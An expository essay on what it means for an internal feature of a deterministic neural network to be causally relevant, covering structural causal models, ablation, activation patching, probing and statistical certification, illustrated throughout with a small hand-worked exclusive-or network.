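# Causal relevance of internal features in deterministic neural networks

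## Networks, features and the problem determinism raises

Causal relevance is the relation researchers assert when they say that something inside a neural network caused something in its output. Such claims are common in interpretability, the field that tries to explain what trained networks compute and how. A researcher may report that a pattern in a language model's internal state causes it to refuse harmful requests, or that a component is responsible for a correct answer. These statements resemble causal claims in medicine or engineering, but a trained network is an unusual subject for them because it computes a fixed function, so the same input always produces the same internal values and the same output. Philosophers have defined causation in terms of interventions, what would have happened otherwise, and probability, and it is not obvious that any of these definitions applies to such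 a network unchanged.

### The forward pass

A neural network consists of simple units. Stanford's teaching slides *Simple Neural Networks and Neural Language Models* give the example of a unit with weights 0.2, 0.3 and 0.9 and a constant, called the bias, of 0.5. The unit receives the numbers 0.5, 0.6 and 0.1, multiplies each by its weight, and adds the products and the bias to get 0.87. A fixed nonlinear function then turns this sum into the unit's activation. The simplest such function is the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, defined as ReLU(z) = max(z, 0), which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. With ReLU, the activation in the example is 0.87; if the sum had been −0.87, the activation would have been 0.

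Units are arranged in layers, and each layer takes the previous layer's activations as its input. In the notation of *Position* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026), the activations of layer 0 are the input x, those of layer l are a(l) = f(l)(a(l−1)), and those of the last layer are the output. A forward pass is one run through this recursion. Training adjusts the weights and biases, which then stay fixed, and the input is the only other thing that enters the recursion. The network is then deterministic, meaning that its weights, biases and input together determine every activation and output score.

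A network small enough to work by hand will serve as the example from here to the end. It has two inputs, a and b, each of which is 0 or 1, with all four combinations equally likely. It has two hidden units and one output:

h1 = ReLU(a + b)
h2 = ReLU(a + b − 1)
y = h1 − 2·h2

| a | b | h1 | h2 | y |
|---|---|----|----|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 0 |

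The output is 1 exactly when a and b differ, a function called exclusive-or. The network has hidden units because no single weighted sum of a and b can produce this function. The first three rows would require a constant of 0 and two weights of 1, which would make the fourth row 2 instead of 0.

### What counts as a feature

Researchers can read activations directly, but they make claims about features, a word with no settled meaning. Joshi and colleagues list four uses of it in the interpretability literature. A feature may be a single neuron (another word for a unit). It may be a direction in the space of activations, whose value is a weighted sum over many neurons. In the currently dominant usage, it is an entry in a dictionary that a second network, a sparse autoencoder, learns in order to rewrite each activation pattern as a combination of a few entries. Or it may be a node in a circuit,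 a subnetwork that researchers think produces some behaviour. Researchers have moved away from neurons partly because many are polysemantic, meaning that they respond strongly to several apparently unrelated concepts. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, go further and treat features as unseen entities that researchers must posit, much as physicists posit subatomic particles.

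*Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, defines a feature associated with a concept as a geometric structure in activation space whose activation is "predictive of, and causally relevant to," the presence or expression of that concept. This definition makes every feature causally relevant. Researchers must still determine whether a given structure counts as a feature, and the survey recommends that they manipulate the structure and see whether behaviour changes. That is a sensible working practice, but the definition does not explain what causal relevance is, because it takes that notion for granted.

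The neutral sense of "feature" is therefore better here. A feature is any quantity computable from a network's activations. In the example, h1 and h2 are features, and so are their sum, h1 + h2, and the quantity that equals 1 when h1 is larger than h2 and 0 otherwise. Features in this sense are plentiful, and whether a given one matters for anything is rightly a separate question.

### The network as a structural causal model

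Researchers usually make causal claims about networks precise by using a structural causal model. *The Hydra Effect* (McGrath, Rahtz et al., 2023) defines such a model as a set of exogenous variables U, whose values come from outside the model; a set of endogenous variables V, whose values the model explains; a set F of deterministic functions, one for each endogenous variable, which compute it from other variables; and a probability distribution P(u) over the values of U. In the model's causal graph, an arrow runs to each endogenous variable from every variable that its function uses.

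A network fits this scheme almost exactly. The input is the exogenous variable, the activations and outputs are the endogenous variables, and the layers supply the functions, so the causal graph is the graph of the computation. Asiaee (2026) states in *Certified Interventional Fidelity* that the input is the only exogenous variable and that the network contains no further randomness, so the network's state on a given input is a list of values rather than a distribution. The necessary probability distribution is over the inputs. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) gives the usual account, in which this distribution represents the behaviour that the researcher wants to explain, such as a model's handling of arithmetic prompts. A complete model in this sense therefore consists of a network and a choice of inputs.

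For the small network, U consists of a and b, V of h1, h2 and y, and F of the three formulas above. P(u) assigns each row of the table a probability of 1/4. Arrows run from both inputs to both hidden units and from both hidden units to y, but not between h1 and h2.

A rule for interventions makes such a model causal rather than just a list of equations. An intervention sets a variable to a value from outside, replacing the function that normally determines it, and leaves every other function unchanged. Judea Pearl's notation for this is do(Z = z′), and McGrath and colleagues write Y(u | do(Z = z′)) for the value that Y takes in the altered model when the outside variables have the values u. For the input a = 0, b = 1, the intervention do(h1 = 0) replaces the formula for h1 with the constant 0. The formula for h2 is unchanged and still gives 0, so the output is 0 − 2·0 = 0, whereas the unaltered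 network gives 1.

Observing that a feature has a value is different from intervening to give it that value. If we observe that h2 = 0, we learn that the input is in one of the first three rows of the table. If we carry out do(h2 = 0), we keep all four rows and set h2 to 0 in each, whatever the values of a and b.

The notation is also ambiguous when the feature is not one of the variables in V. For example, do(h1 + h2 = 1) could mean setting h1 to 1 and h2 to 0, which makes y equal to 1, or setting h1 to 0 and h2 to 1, which makes y equal to −2. For a direction in a space of several thousand neurons, the number of ways to set the feature to a given value is unlimited.

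### Claims about a behaviour and claims about one output

The claim that a feature matters for refusal is different from the claim that it is why the model refused on a particular occasion, but interpretability papers often conflate the two. Joshi and colleagues separate them with Pearl's ladder of causal questions. One kind of question is how a manipulation changes the rate of refusal over a set of prompts. Another is what change in the activations would have produced a refusal on a single prompt where a user got past the model's safeguards. An answer about that prompt does not carry over to others without further argument. An average effect does not settle what happened on a single prompt either, since an effect measured over a thousand prompts may come entirely from fifty of them.

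The small network illustrates the difference between single-case and general effects. McGrath and colleagues define the total effect of changing Z from z to z′ on Y as Y(u | do(Z = z′)) − Y(u | do(Z = z)), for a single setting u of the outside variables. If z′ is 0 and z is the value h1 would have had anyway, the total effect of do(h1 = 0) on y is 0 on the first row of the table, −1 on the second and third, and −2 on the fourth, where h1 falls from 2 to 0 and y from 0 to −2. The general effect is the average of these four single-case effects over the input distribution, which is −1. If the fourth row is removed and the other three are weighted equally, the average becomes −2/3, although the network is the same. Asiaee therefore insists that anyone who reports such an average should state the distribution of inputs and interventions it was taken over. McGrath and colleagues work at both levels,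 defining effects for individual prompts and then computing them for 1,209 factual prompts, such as one about which sport Honus Wagner played.

Philosophers and computer scientists study single-case causal claims under the name of actual causation, where an actual cause is a particular event that caused a particular outcome. *Computing Actual Causes for Neural Network Predictions under Structured Causal Inputs* (2026) applies the idea to individual predictions. Joshi and colleagues call single-case claims "largely unverifiable without controlled supervision", because the standard method for computing a counterfactual starts by inferring the outside factors behind the observed case, before intervening. That inference is hard in most sciences, but it seems trivial in a deterministic network whose input is recorded, because the input is the only outside factor and one more forward pass computes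 the rest. Their pessimism seems better founded for claims about human concepts such as honesty, whose relation to the activations is uncertain, than for claims about the activations themselves.

### Sampling and rounding

A chatbot can give different answers to the same question for two separate reasons, but neither shows that these systems are nondeterministic in the relevant sense.

The first is sampling. A language model takes a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and computes a score, or logit, for every token that might come next. A function called softmax turns the scores into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the sum of the exponentials. With only two candidate tokens, scored 2 and 0, the first would get a probability of e²/(e² + 1), or about 0.88. These probabilities are part of the network's output, and the prompt fixes them just as it fixes every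 other activation. The randomness comes afterwards, when a separate procedure draws a token according to the probabilities. That token is added to the prompt, and the next forward pass is again a fixed function of its input. McGrath and colleagues note that networks with internal noise, such as diffusion models, fit the same framework if the sources of noise are added as further exogenous variables. The random draw of a token can be treated the same way.

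The second source of variation remains even when the system always picks the highest-scoring token, a setting known as temperature zero or greedy decoding. Computers store numbers to limited precision, so the order of an addition can affect its result. In an extreme case from Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, (0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ comes out as 0, but 0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) comes out as 0.1. Servers process many users' requests together in batches, and the batch size affects the order in which the hardware adds numbers. According to *Stochastic CHAOS* (2026), the resulting differences are usually a few units in the last stored digit, too small to change which token scores highest unless two candidates are nearly tied. If the chosen token does change, the rest of the text can change too. *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?* (2026) gives the same explanation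 for prompts that produce different text when processed in a batch than when processed alone. The logits and probabilities also shift slightly, as *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) points out, so the differences affect sampled text too.

Tiny differences in the scores can lead to larger differences in the answers. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) compared greedy decoding across twelve combinations of processor type, processor count and batch size. For one reasoning model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, accuracy on a set of competition mathematics problems had a standard deviation of up to 9% with 16-bit arithmetic and hardly varied with 32-bit arithmetic.

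This variation seems to come mostly from an unrecorded input rather than from chance. Thinking Machines Lab multiplied the same two matrices a thousand times on one graphics processor and got results identical to the last bit. *Stochastic CHAOS* lists the scheduling of parallel threads among the reasons the order of addition varies, but Thinking Machines Lab rejects that explanation for ordinary forward passes, which contain no operation whose order depends on which processor core finishes first. Given exactly the same set of requests, the server returns exactly the same results. A single user sees variation because the batch size depends on other people's requests, which the user cannot see. In a structural causal model, determinism returns if batch size and hardware are either included among the exogenous variables or held fixed. *The Token Not Taken* (2026) likewise distinguishes between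 fixing the seed of the random number generator, which deals with sampling, and using software whose results do not depend on the batch, which deals with rounding. Ayonrinde and Jaburi's claim that interpretability experiments are perfectly reproducible is true of the mathematical function, and of a running system once these sources of variation are controlled.

### What determinism takes away

In one respect, this makes networks ideal for studying causation. McGrath and colleagues observe that researchers know a network's causal model completely, can read every variable and can intervene wherever they like, which is nearly the reverse of the usual situation in science. But complete knowledge of the model leaves open what it means to say that one variable was a cause of another on a given occasion.

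One idea about causation is that a cause makes its effect more probable than it would otherwise be. On the input a = 1, b = 1, h2 equals 1 and y equals 0. To test whether h2 = 1 raised the probability of y = 0, one compares the probability of y = 0 given h2 = 1 with its probability given h2 = 0. But once the input is fixed, h2 = 1 has probability 1 and h2 = 0 has probability 0, so the first conditional probability is 1 and the second is 0/0, which is undefined. The same problem arises on every input and in every deterministic network, however large, because every event inside the network has probability 0 or 1 once the input is fixed. Sampling the output does not help much. It gives the drawn token an intermediate probability, but the upstream feature still has one value with certainty, so the probability of the token given any other value is still undefined. If the input instead varies over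 the four equally likely rows, h2 = 1 has probability 1/4 and y = 1 has probability 1/2. It is disputable whether these are the right probabilities for a causal claim or merely reflect how often each input occurs, and philosophers disagree about what an objective chance is.

Most definitions that don't use probabilities rely on whether the output would have been different had the feature been different. Determinism makes it hard to find a suitable case in which the feature differs. On the input a = 1, b = 1, the network always sets h2 to 1. Switching to another input can make h2 equal to 0, but it also changes h1, so it is no longer clear which of the two made the difference. Experimenters can instead overwrite h2 from outside, by ablating the feature (replacing its value with a fixed or uninformative one) or patching in its value from another run. Setting h2 to 0 this way leaves h1 at 2,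 a combination that appears in no row of the table.

People who agree on every number in the table could still disagree about whether h2 is causally relevant to y. The formula for y contains h2, with a larger weight than h1, but on three of the four inputs h2 is 0 and its term contributes nothing to the sum. Even in the single case a = 0, b = 1, where h2 is 0 and y is 1, h2 may have had no part in the output, or y may be 1 partly because h2 stayed at 0.

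## Relevance as a difference made by an intervention

Whether h2 matters to y, when it is 0 on three of the four inputs, depends on what mattering requires. Galles and Pearl (1997), in *Axioms of causal relevance*, require very little: X matters to Y if setting X from outside would change Y in at least one case. They state the condition by way of its opposite. X is causally irrelevant to Y given Z if

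Y(u | do(X = x, Z = z, W = w)) = Y(u | do(X = x′, Z = z, W = w))

for every setting u of the outside variables, every pair of values x and x′, every value z, and every value w of any further set of variables W. In words, with Z held fixed, no change of X alters Y, whatever the input and whatever else one holds fixed as well. X is relevant to Y if this equality fails even once.

Let Z be h1. On the input a = 0, b = 0, with h1 held at 0, setting h2 to 0 gives y = 0 and setting it to 1 gives y = −2. The equality fails, so h2 is relevant to y. It never fails in the opposite direction, because overwriting y doesn't change h2. The two variables still carry information about each other, so anyone who learns that y = 1 can infer that h2 = 0.

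The definition compares pairs of numbers and makes no reference to how often an input occurs or how probable a value of h2 is. It therefore avoids the 0/0 that determinism produced for chance-raising. On the input a = 1, b = 1 the event h2 = 0 has probability zero, but under do(h2 = 0) the network has a perfectly definite output, 2. Galles and Pearl point out that such values are well defined even when the input and the imposed value are incompatible in the unaltered model. (They also give a weaker, probabilistic version of irrelevance.)

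The clause about further variables W can change whether a variable counts as relevant. Suppose a unit x, which is never negative, feeds a second unit w = ReLU(x), and the output is y = x − w + a. Setting x to either 0 or 5 gives y = a, because w follows x and cancels it. If we hold w at 0, however, moving x from 0 to 5 raises y by 5. Galles and Pearl use an example of this kind to argue that we should count x as relevant, since x enters the formula for y and only the response of w conceals its effect.

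### What makes a manipulation an intervention

Replacing a formula is easy to write down. An experimenter who manipulates a real system can't always be sure of having done that and nothing else, so the philosopher James Woodward set out in 2003 what a manipulation must be like to count as an intervention. Buijsman, in *Machine Learning models as Mathematics*, quotes his four conditions in full. Let I be the manipulation, X the variable it targets and Y the outcome. Then:

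1. I causes X.
2. I works as a switch. For some values of I, X depends on I alone and no longer on its other causes.
3. I influences Y only by way of X.
4. I is statistically independent of any other cause of Y that acts along a path avoiding X.

On Woodward's account of causation, as Millière and Buckner summarise it in *Interventionist Methods for Interpreting Deep Neural Networks*, X is a direct cause of Y if and only if some possible intervention on X would change Y or its probability distribution, with all other variables in the system held fixed.

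Code that overwrites h2 after the network computes its hidden layer and before it computes y can satisfy all four conditions. Editing the input can't satisfy them all, because it also changes h1, which affects y through a path that doesn't include h2.

The independence condition is easier to violate by accident. A researcher might set h2 to 0 only on inputs where both a and b are 1, then compare the average output of those runs with the average output of all the others. The altered runs give 2 and the others average 2/3, a difference of 4/3. The real effect of the overwrite on that input is 2, because y would have been 0 without it. The comparison is wrong because the researcher chose when to intervene based on a and b, which also determine h1. In a deterministic network, the researcher can easily avoid this error by running the same input twice, once with the overwrite and once without,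 so that everything upstream of the feature is identical in the two runs.

### Total, direct and indirect effects

Relevance is yes or no, but researchers usually want to know how much a feature matters and by what route. The total effect of moving Z from z to z′, which McGrath and colleagues compute, is the change in Y when everything downstream of Z responds as it normally would. The direct effect is the change in Y when Z moves but every variable between Z and Y keeps the value it had under z. The indirect effect is the change in Y when Z stays at z but the variables in between take the values they would have under z′.

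In the example with the cancelling unit, changing x from 0 to 5 has a direct effect of +5, an indirect effect of −5 and a total effect of 0. An experiment that measures only total effects would therefore miss a unit that is relevant in Galles and Pearl's sense.

For h2 in the exclusive-or network the calculation is short, because nothing lies between h2 and y. Raising h2 by 1 with h1 held fixed changes the output by

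(h1 − 2(h2 + 1)) − (h1 − 2·h2) = −2.

Neither a nor b appears in the result, so the effect is the same on every input, including the three on which h2 is normally 0. This effect is one defensible answer to what h2 contributes on those inputs, since its term in the sum is zero but y would change if that term were not zero.

The inputs affect the output only through h1 and h2. Take b = 1 and move a from 0 to 1. The output falls from 1 to 0, a total effect of −1. If only h1 responds, going from 1 to 2, the output rises by 1. If only h2 responds, going from 0 to 1, the output falls by 2. These two effects add up to the total because y is a weighted sum of h1 and h2. With a ReLU at the output, so that y = ReLU(h1 − 2·h2), the effect through h1 would be +1 and the effect through h2 would be −1, which sum to 0, while the total would still be −1. In most real networks, then, we can't expect the effects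 through individual components to add up to the total effect.

The vocabulary of the interpretability literature is slightly different. Mueller, Brinkmann and colleagues (2024), in *The Quest for the Right Mediator*, treat a network's components as mediators, that is, as variables through which the input acts on the output. They define the indirect effect for a mediator z as

IE = m(x | z = z1) − m(x | do(z = z2)),

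where m is some measure of the output, z1 is the value z naturally takes on input x, and z2 is a replacement. Apart from the sign, this is the same subtraction as the total effect of z on the output. The word "indirect" describes the input's influence, which passes through z. It fits best when z2 comes from a second input, since there is then a change of input whose influence z transmits. When z2 is simply zero, the quantity is better understood as an effect of z itself.

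### Ablation and activation patching

The two standard experiments differ mainly in the replacement value z2. In an ablation, the researcher runs the network on an input, overwrites the chosen feature with zero or with its mean over many inputs, lets the later layers compute as usual, and compares the result with the unaltered run. Millière and Buckner call this the simplest kind of intervention on a network and compare it to lesion-like experiments in biology, such as removing a gene to find out what it contributes.

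The output of the exclusive-or network under three ways of overwriting h2 is as follows.

| a | b | unaltered y | h2 raised by 1 | h2 set to 0 | h2 set to its mean, 1/4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | −2 | 0 | −0.5 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | −1 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | −1 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | −2 | 2 | 1.5 |

Setting h2 to 0 changes nothing on the first three inputs, where h2 is already 0. Forcing a variable to the value it would have had anyway leaves every other variable unchanged, a principle Galles and Pearl call composition. Averaged over the four inputs, zero ablation raises y by 0.5, and mean ablation changes it by 0 because three decreases of 0.5 offset one increase of 1.5. A researcher who reported only the average change under mean ablation would conclude that h2 has no effect, even though the ablation changed the output on every input. Averaging the absolute changes avoids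 this mistake and gives 0.5 for zero ablation and 0.75 for mean ablation.

Activation patching requires two inputs and three runs. The researcher first runs the network on a clean input, for which the network shows the behaviour of interest, and stores the activations. A second run, on a corrupted input that differs in some relevant respect, gives a baseline. The researcher then runs the corrupted input again, but overwrites one feature with its value from the clean run. If the output moves towards its clean value, the researcher infers that the feature carries some of the difference between the inputs.

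Let the clean input be a = 1, b = 1, with output 0, and the corrupted input a = 1, b = 0, with output 1. Patching the clean value of h2 into the corrupted run gives 1 − 2·1 = −1. Patching h1 instead gives 2 − 0 = 2. Asiaee scores such results with a common measure called recovery, which is (patched output − corrupted output)/(clean output − corrupted output), clipped to between 0 and 1. For h2 the fraction is (−1 − 1)/(0 − 1) = 2, which clips to 1. For h1 it is −1, which clips to 0. Only patching both units restores the clean output, since patching h2 alone gives an output as far below 0 as the corrupted output is above it. Judged by these scores, however, h2 seems to carry the whole difference and h1 none of it.

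### Information and use

Before interventions became common, researchers mostly studied features with probes. A probe is a separate classifier trained to predict some property of the input, such as whether a word is a noun, from a network's activations. Harding (2023), in *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, gives three criteria for whether activations represent a property: they should bear information about it, the system should use that information to perform its task, and it should be possible for them to misrepresent it. Harding explains that a probe that predicts the property well on new examples shows that the activations bear information about it, but provides no evidence that the system uses that information.

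Millière and Buckner compare probing to throwing block letters into a pond. With good enough equipment, someone might recover the word from the ripples, but this would not show that the pond represents it. A hidden unit in a network can also carry information that has no effect on the output. For example, we could add a third hidden unit, h3 = ReLU(a), to the exclusive-or network and give it an outgoing weight of 0. A probe could recover a from h3 without error, but no intervention on h3 would change y, so h3 is causally irrelevant to y even by the very permissive standard above.

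In the original network, the unit h1 is 1 exactly when a and b differ, and 0 or 2 otherwise, so a flexible enough probe can read the correct answer to the whole task from h1 alone. But the network's output layer computes a weighted sum, and no weighted sum of h1 and a constant equals 1 when h1 is 1 and 0 when h1 is 0 or 2, so the output layer can't extract the answer from h1 alone. To test whether a network uses information, Harding therefore wants researchers to choose probes that are plausible stand-ins for the rest of the network. If the later layers are linear, the probes should be linear too. Harding admits that it is an open problem which probes qualify.

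Harding proposes testing whether a system uses the information an activation carries about a property by intervening on the activation. The intervention reduces that information, according to all the plausible successful probes, and leaves the activation otherwise unchanged. The information is reduced when the probes' predictions of the property become less certain. If the intervention degrades the system's performance, the system was using the information.

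Ordinary zero ablation can fail this test. Consider a probe on h2 that gives the property "both inputs are 1" a probability near 0 at h2 = 0, near 1 at h2 = 1, and 1/2 halfway between. Setting h2 to 0 on the input a = 1, b = 1 leaves the probe as confident as before but wrong, so the ablation supplies misinformation instead of removing information. To make the probe uncertain, the researcher would set h2 to 1/2. The outputs, in the order of the table, would then be −1, 0, 0 and 1, each off by exactly 1. Performance therefore degrades on every input, whereas zero ablation damages only one. Leaving the activation "otherwise unchanged" is difficult even here, because h2 = 1 also implies that a is 1, and any change that hides one fact hides the other.

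The claim that a network uses a feature is therefore stronger than the claim that the feature is relevant. A feature can be relevant to the output because overwriting it disturbs the calculation, even if the network does not rely on it for the property the researcher has in mind. Mueller and colleagues are similarly cautious about sparse autoencoders, which they classify as correlational. Training one finds structure in the activations, but researchers need further interventions to show that the structure matters to behaviour.

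### Why almost everything is relevant

The 1997 definition is permissive, which helps it catch concealed influences such as the cancelling unit but is also its main weakness. *A Calculus for Causal Relevance* (Bonet, 2001) makes this weakness plain by proving that the graph of relevance relations is the same as the graph of non-trivial arguments. X is a non-trivial argument of Y's function if, for some input and some values of the other arguments, changing X changes the function's value. So if X ever makes a difference to the value of Y's function, X is relevant to Y with all the remaining variables held fixed.

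In a densely connected layer, each unit takes a weighted sum of all the units in the previous layer, and ordinary training hardly ever leaves a weight at exactly zero. When the weights are nonzero, every unit in the last hidden layer is relevant to every output score, even if its weight is a billionth. Units in earlier layers are almost always relevant too. Relevance does not automatically pass along a chain of variables, but W can be any set with any values, so one can usually hold the neighbouring units at values that let a change in the earlier unit reach the output.

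A unit's relevance does not depend on how often it is active. If we exclude the input a = 1, b = 1, h2 is 0 on every remaining input, but it is still relevant to y because do(h2 = 1) lowers the output by 2.

The definition does exclude h3, which has zero weight, and anything the network computes after the output in question. In a language model that reads from left to right, for example, activations at a later word are irrelevant to the prediction at an earlier one. But a researcher who says that an attention head (a component that moves information between words) is causally relevant to refusal surely means more than that its weights aren't all zero. Millière and Buckner cite several studies in which researchers switched off many attention heads in trained language models with little observable effect on performance. Nearly all of those heads would still count as relevant under the definition,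 since some have little effect only because other heads compensate for their loss, and others have a real but tiny influence.

### Effects above a threshold

The usual fix is to measure the size of the effect and count a feature as relevant only if the effect exceeds some threshold. This matches what researchers do, and it classifies the unit with a weight of a billionth as irrelevant, which fits intuition. But it loses the independence from probabilities that made the definition attractive.

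Suppose the measure is the average change in y when we set h2 to 0, and the threshold is 0.1. Only the input a = 1, b = 1 contributes, with a change of 2, so the average is twice the share of such inputs. With the same weights, h2 is therefore relevant if that share is one quarter, which gives an average of 0.5, but irrelevant if it is one in a hundred, which gives 0.02. One could avoid depending on the input distribution by taking the largest effect over all inputs and all replacement values. But that effect has no upper limit, because y falls by 2 for every unit added to h2, so the researcher would have to choose a permitted range for h2 instead.

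Asiaee wants every such average reported with its distributions of inputs and interventions, and builds a statistical method around this dependence. The researcher picks a score that ranges from 0 to 1 and makes a claim about its average over the declared distributions, for instance that the mean recovery is at least 0.90. The average has to be estimated because nobody can run every prompt. This is harder than it looks because researchers tend to watch results as they come in and stop when they look convincing, which an ordinary confidence interval doesn't allow for.

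Asiaee replaces the ordinary interval with a confidence sequence, a series of intervals that, with 95% probability, all contain the true average, however many runs the researcher makes. Simple versions use Hoeffding's inequality, which requires only the number of runs and the range of the score. With 2,000 runs, the ordinary Hoeffding interval extends about 0.03 either side of the estimate, and the version that permits repeated checking extends about 0.07.

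A sharper method uses a hypothetical gambler for each candidate value of the true average. The gambler bets against that value at odds that would be fair if it were correct. If the value is correct, the gambler has at most a 5% chance of ever multiplying the starting stake by 20. The researcher can therefore discard every candidate against which the gambler's stake has grown that much.

The betting method can need far fewer runs than the Hoeffding version. Asiaee tested circuits of 3 to 13 attention heads in GPT-2 Small, an early language model, on a task where the model must work out who receives something. For example, the right completion of "Mary and John went to the store and John gave a drink to" is "Mary". Restoring a circuit's activations from a clean prompt recovered between 0.959 and 0.972 of the clean behaviour on average. For the 13-head circuit, betting certified a recovery of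 at least 0.90 after 102 runs, while the Hoeffding version needed 1,875. Certifying a recovery of at least 0.95 took 357 runs with betting, and the Hoeffding version had not certified it by the limit of 2,000 runs.

The investigator chooses the threshold for certification. After 2,000 runs, the lower confidence bound was 0.953 for the 7-head circuit and 0.966 for the 13-head one. Both circuits pass a threshold of 0.95, but only the 13-head circuit passes 0.96, and nothing about GPT-2 makes either threshold the correct one. Searching for relevant components creates another statistical problem, because the best-looking of many candidates will tend to look better than it is. Asiaee's simplest correction divides the permitted error probability by the number of candidates. For all 144 attention heads in GPT-2 Small, a 5% error rate would become about 0.03% per head.

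The choice of interventions matters even more than the cut-off in Asiaee's other experiment. It compared a network that classifies handwritten digits with several simplified versions of it, measuring how often the original and a simplified version still agreed after the same internal values were swapped in from another image. When each value had a 10% chance of being swapped, the best simplification, which kept 256 of the 512 units in one layer, agreed with the original 99% of the time, and 64 runs were enough to certify agreement of at least 90%. With the same networks and a 50% chance of swapping, that simplification's agreement fell to 69%, and no simplification came near 90%. Asiaee acknowledges that the method certifies an estimate for a given score and given distributions, and can't establish that the score captures the causal structure of interest. The method is therefore a good remedy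 for careless estimation, and it forces investigators to declare their choices, though the definition of relevance still depends on those choices.

### Whether a mathematical object has causes

All of this assumes that a network's components can be causes, which Buijsman denies. He argues that a machine-learning model is a mathematical function that approximates a relation between inputs and outputs, and that researchers who explain its behaviour want to understand that function. A model is also software, which several philosophers regard as an abstract specification distinct from any computer that runs it. On either view, the model is an abstract object whose output depends on its input and internal values, but strictly speaking nothing in it is a cause.

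The denial is less damaging than it sounds, because Buijsman restates Woodward's conditions for an intervention without the word "cause" and finds that a network still meets them. The intervention I must change the variable X, and it does, because the alternative situation we consider is one in which X has changed. X must also stop depending on whatever normally fixes it, which happens when we replace its formula. I must affect the outcome only through X. This holds because a change to the input can reach the output only through the function that the model implements, and a change to the training data can reach the learned function only through the training procedure. Finally, I must be independent of other influences, and it is as long as we don't tie it to other parts of the system.

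The direction of dependence remains in doubt. The equation y = h1 − 2·h2 can also be written h2 = (h1 − y)/2, and the algebra does not determine whether h2 explains y or y explains h2. Some philosophers of mathematics reply that dependence runs only one way because a given input fixes the output, while many inputs could give the same output. Buijsman, following the philosopher Marc Lange, finds this insufficient because software can already calculate the smallest change of input that would produce a desired output. Once we specify what "smallest" means, there is often a single answer, so we can say what the input would have been had the output been different. Buijsman instead uses the order of execution to settle the direction. Any computer that runs the model must compute the hidden layer before the output, and overwriting the output during a run does not change the input.

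Defenders of causal language can point out that each forward pass is a physical process, in which a chip changes the electrical states of its memory step by step. When a researcher patches h2, the hardware stores a different number, and this causes later states of the machine to differ. Erasmus and colleagues (2021), whom Buijsman quotes, describe a network that reads mammograms as having causal processes in its layers and causal interactions between them. Buijsman agrees that the chip contains causal processes but replies that they are not what researchers want to explain. The same model could run on different hardware, and we judge a run by whether it computed the function correctly, without bugs or faults.

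The physical reply seems adequate for interventions on single neurons, because the machine normally stores their values somewhere during the computation. It needs more work for other features, such as the component of an activation pattern along some direction, which may not be stored anywhere until a researcher writes code to calculate it. Such a component could still be a cause, since we treat the temperature of a gas as a cause even though it isn't located in any one molecule. But a defender of the reply has to specify which physical states count as which values of the feature, because the hardware doesn't determine this. Buijsman's position also seems to need the causes it sets aside, because it takes the direction of dependence from the causal order of physical runs.

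If he is right, researchers would run the same ablations and patches and get the same numbers. They could keep their structural causal models, reading each arrow as dependence, but they would have to justify the arrows' direction by the order of computation. They could no longer directly use theories of explanation that rely on physical processes. Hardware faults and the rounding differences that come from batch size would belong to the machine, not the model, whereas on the physical reading they are causes of the output like any others.

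Researchers also have reason to look for explanations that involve no intervention. Buijsman's example is a theorem about fairness between two groups. Except in special cases, such as when the predicted condition is equally common in both groups, no model can give both groups the same rates of positive predictions, correct positives and correct negatives all at once. Ablating a model's units will not explain why it meets two of these criteria but fails the third, because every other model would face the same constraint.

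## Counterfactual dependence and the causes of a single output

The average effect of overwriting h2 does not explain why the exclusive-or network returned 0 on one particular input. The usual starting point for single cases is the but-for test, under which a feature's value caused the output if the output would have been different without it. *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects* (Mueller, 2024) traces the idea to David Hume and, in its modern form, to David Lewis. Under Lewis's 1973 definition, an event E causally depends on an event C if E would have occurred had C occurred, and would not have occurred had C not occurred.

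When a and b are both 1, h2 is 1 and y is 0. Setting h2 to 0 changes y to 2, so h2 = 1 is a but-for cause of y = 0. This test uses only one input, so its result doesn't depend on how often each input occurs, as it can when researchers compare an average effect with a threshold.

The researcher still has to choose an alternative value for h2 and decide what counts as the outcome. On the input a = 0, b = 1, h2 is already 0, so "without h2" has no meaning until the researcher picks another value, such as 1, which would lower y from 1 to −1. On the input a = 1, b = 1, lowering h2 from 1 to 0.9 raises y from 0 to 0.2. This changes the outcome if the outcome is the exact value of y, but not if the outcome is that y lies below 1/2. In a language model, the outcome could be the exact logit of a token or the fact that this token scored highest.

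### What a rerun can settle

A doctor who gives a patient a drug never finds out how the same patient would have fared without it, because nobody can restore the patient's earlier state. Clinical trials compare groups, which gives an average effect but leaves the effect on each patient uncertain. A deterministic network avoids this problem because running it doesn't change its weights, so researchers can rerun it with one value changed.

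Joshi and colleagues nevertheless doubt that activation patching can settle counterfactual questions. Suppose a model completes "The Eiffel Tower is in" with "Paris", and we ask what it would have produced if its layer-5 activations had been those it computes for "The Colosseum is in". In their view, patching replaces the activations but doesn't provide the structural model needed to infer the background factors that led to "Paris" and use them to recompute the output.

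This seems too strict when the input is recorded, because the network itself is the structural model and we can answer the question by running it with the patch. We can also answer the safety question they raise, whether an output would have been harmful had nobody intervened on the model, by running the model again without the intervention.

Their doubts have more force when some information about the run is missing. Suppose a model gives two tokens the scores 2 and 0, so the first has a probability of 0.88. Ablating some feature would make both scores 0 and both probabilities 0.5. The sampling code draws a number between 0 and 1 and picks the first token if the number is below that token's probability. If the draw was 0.3, the ablation would not have changed the token, but if it was 0.7, it would have. A researcher who has the text but not the draw can't tell whether the feature was a but-for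 cause. The researcher also needs to know the sampling code. A program that picked the second token when the draw was below that token's probability would produce the same frequencies, but the ablation would then have changed the token for a draw of 0.3.

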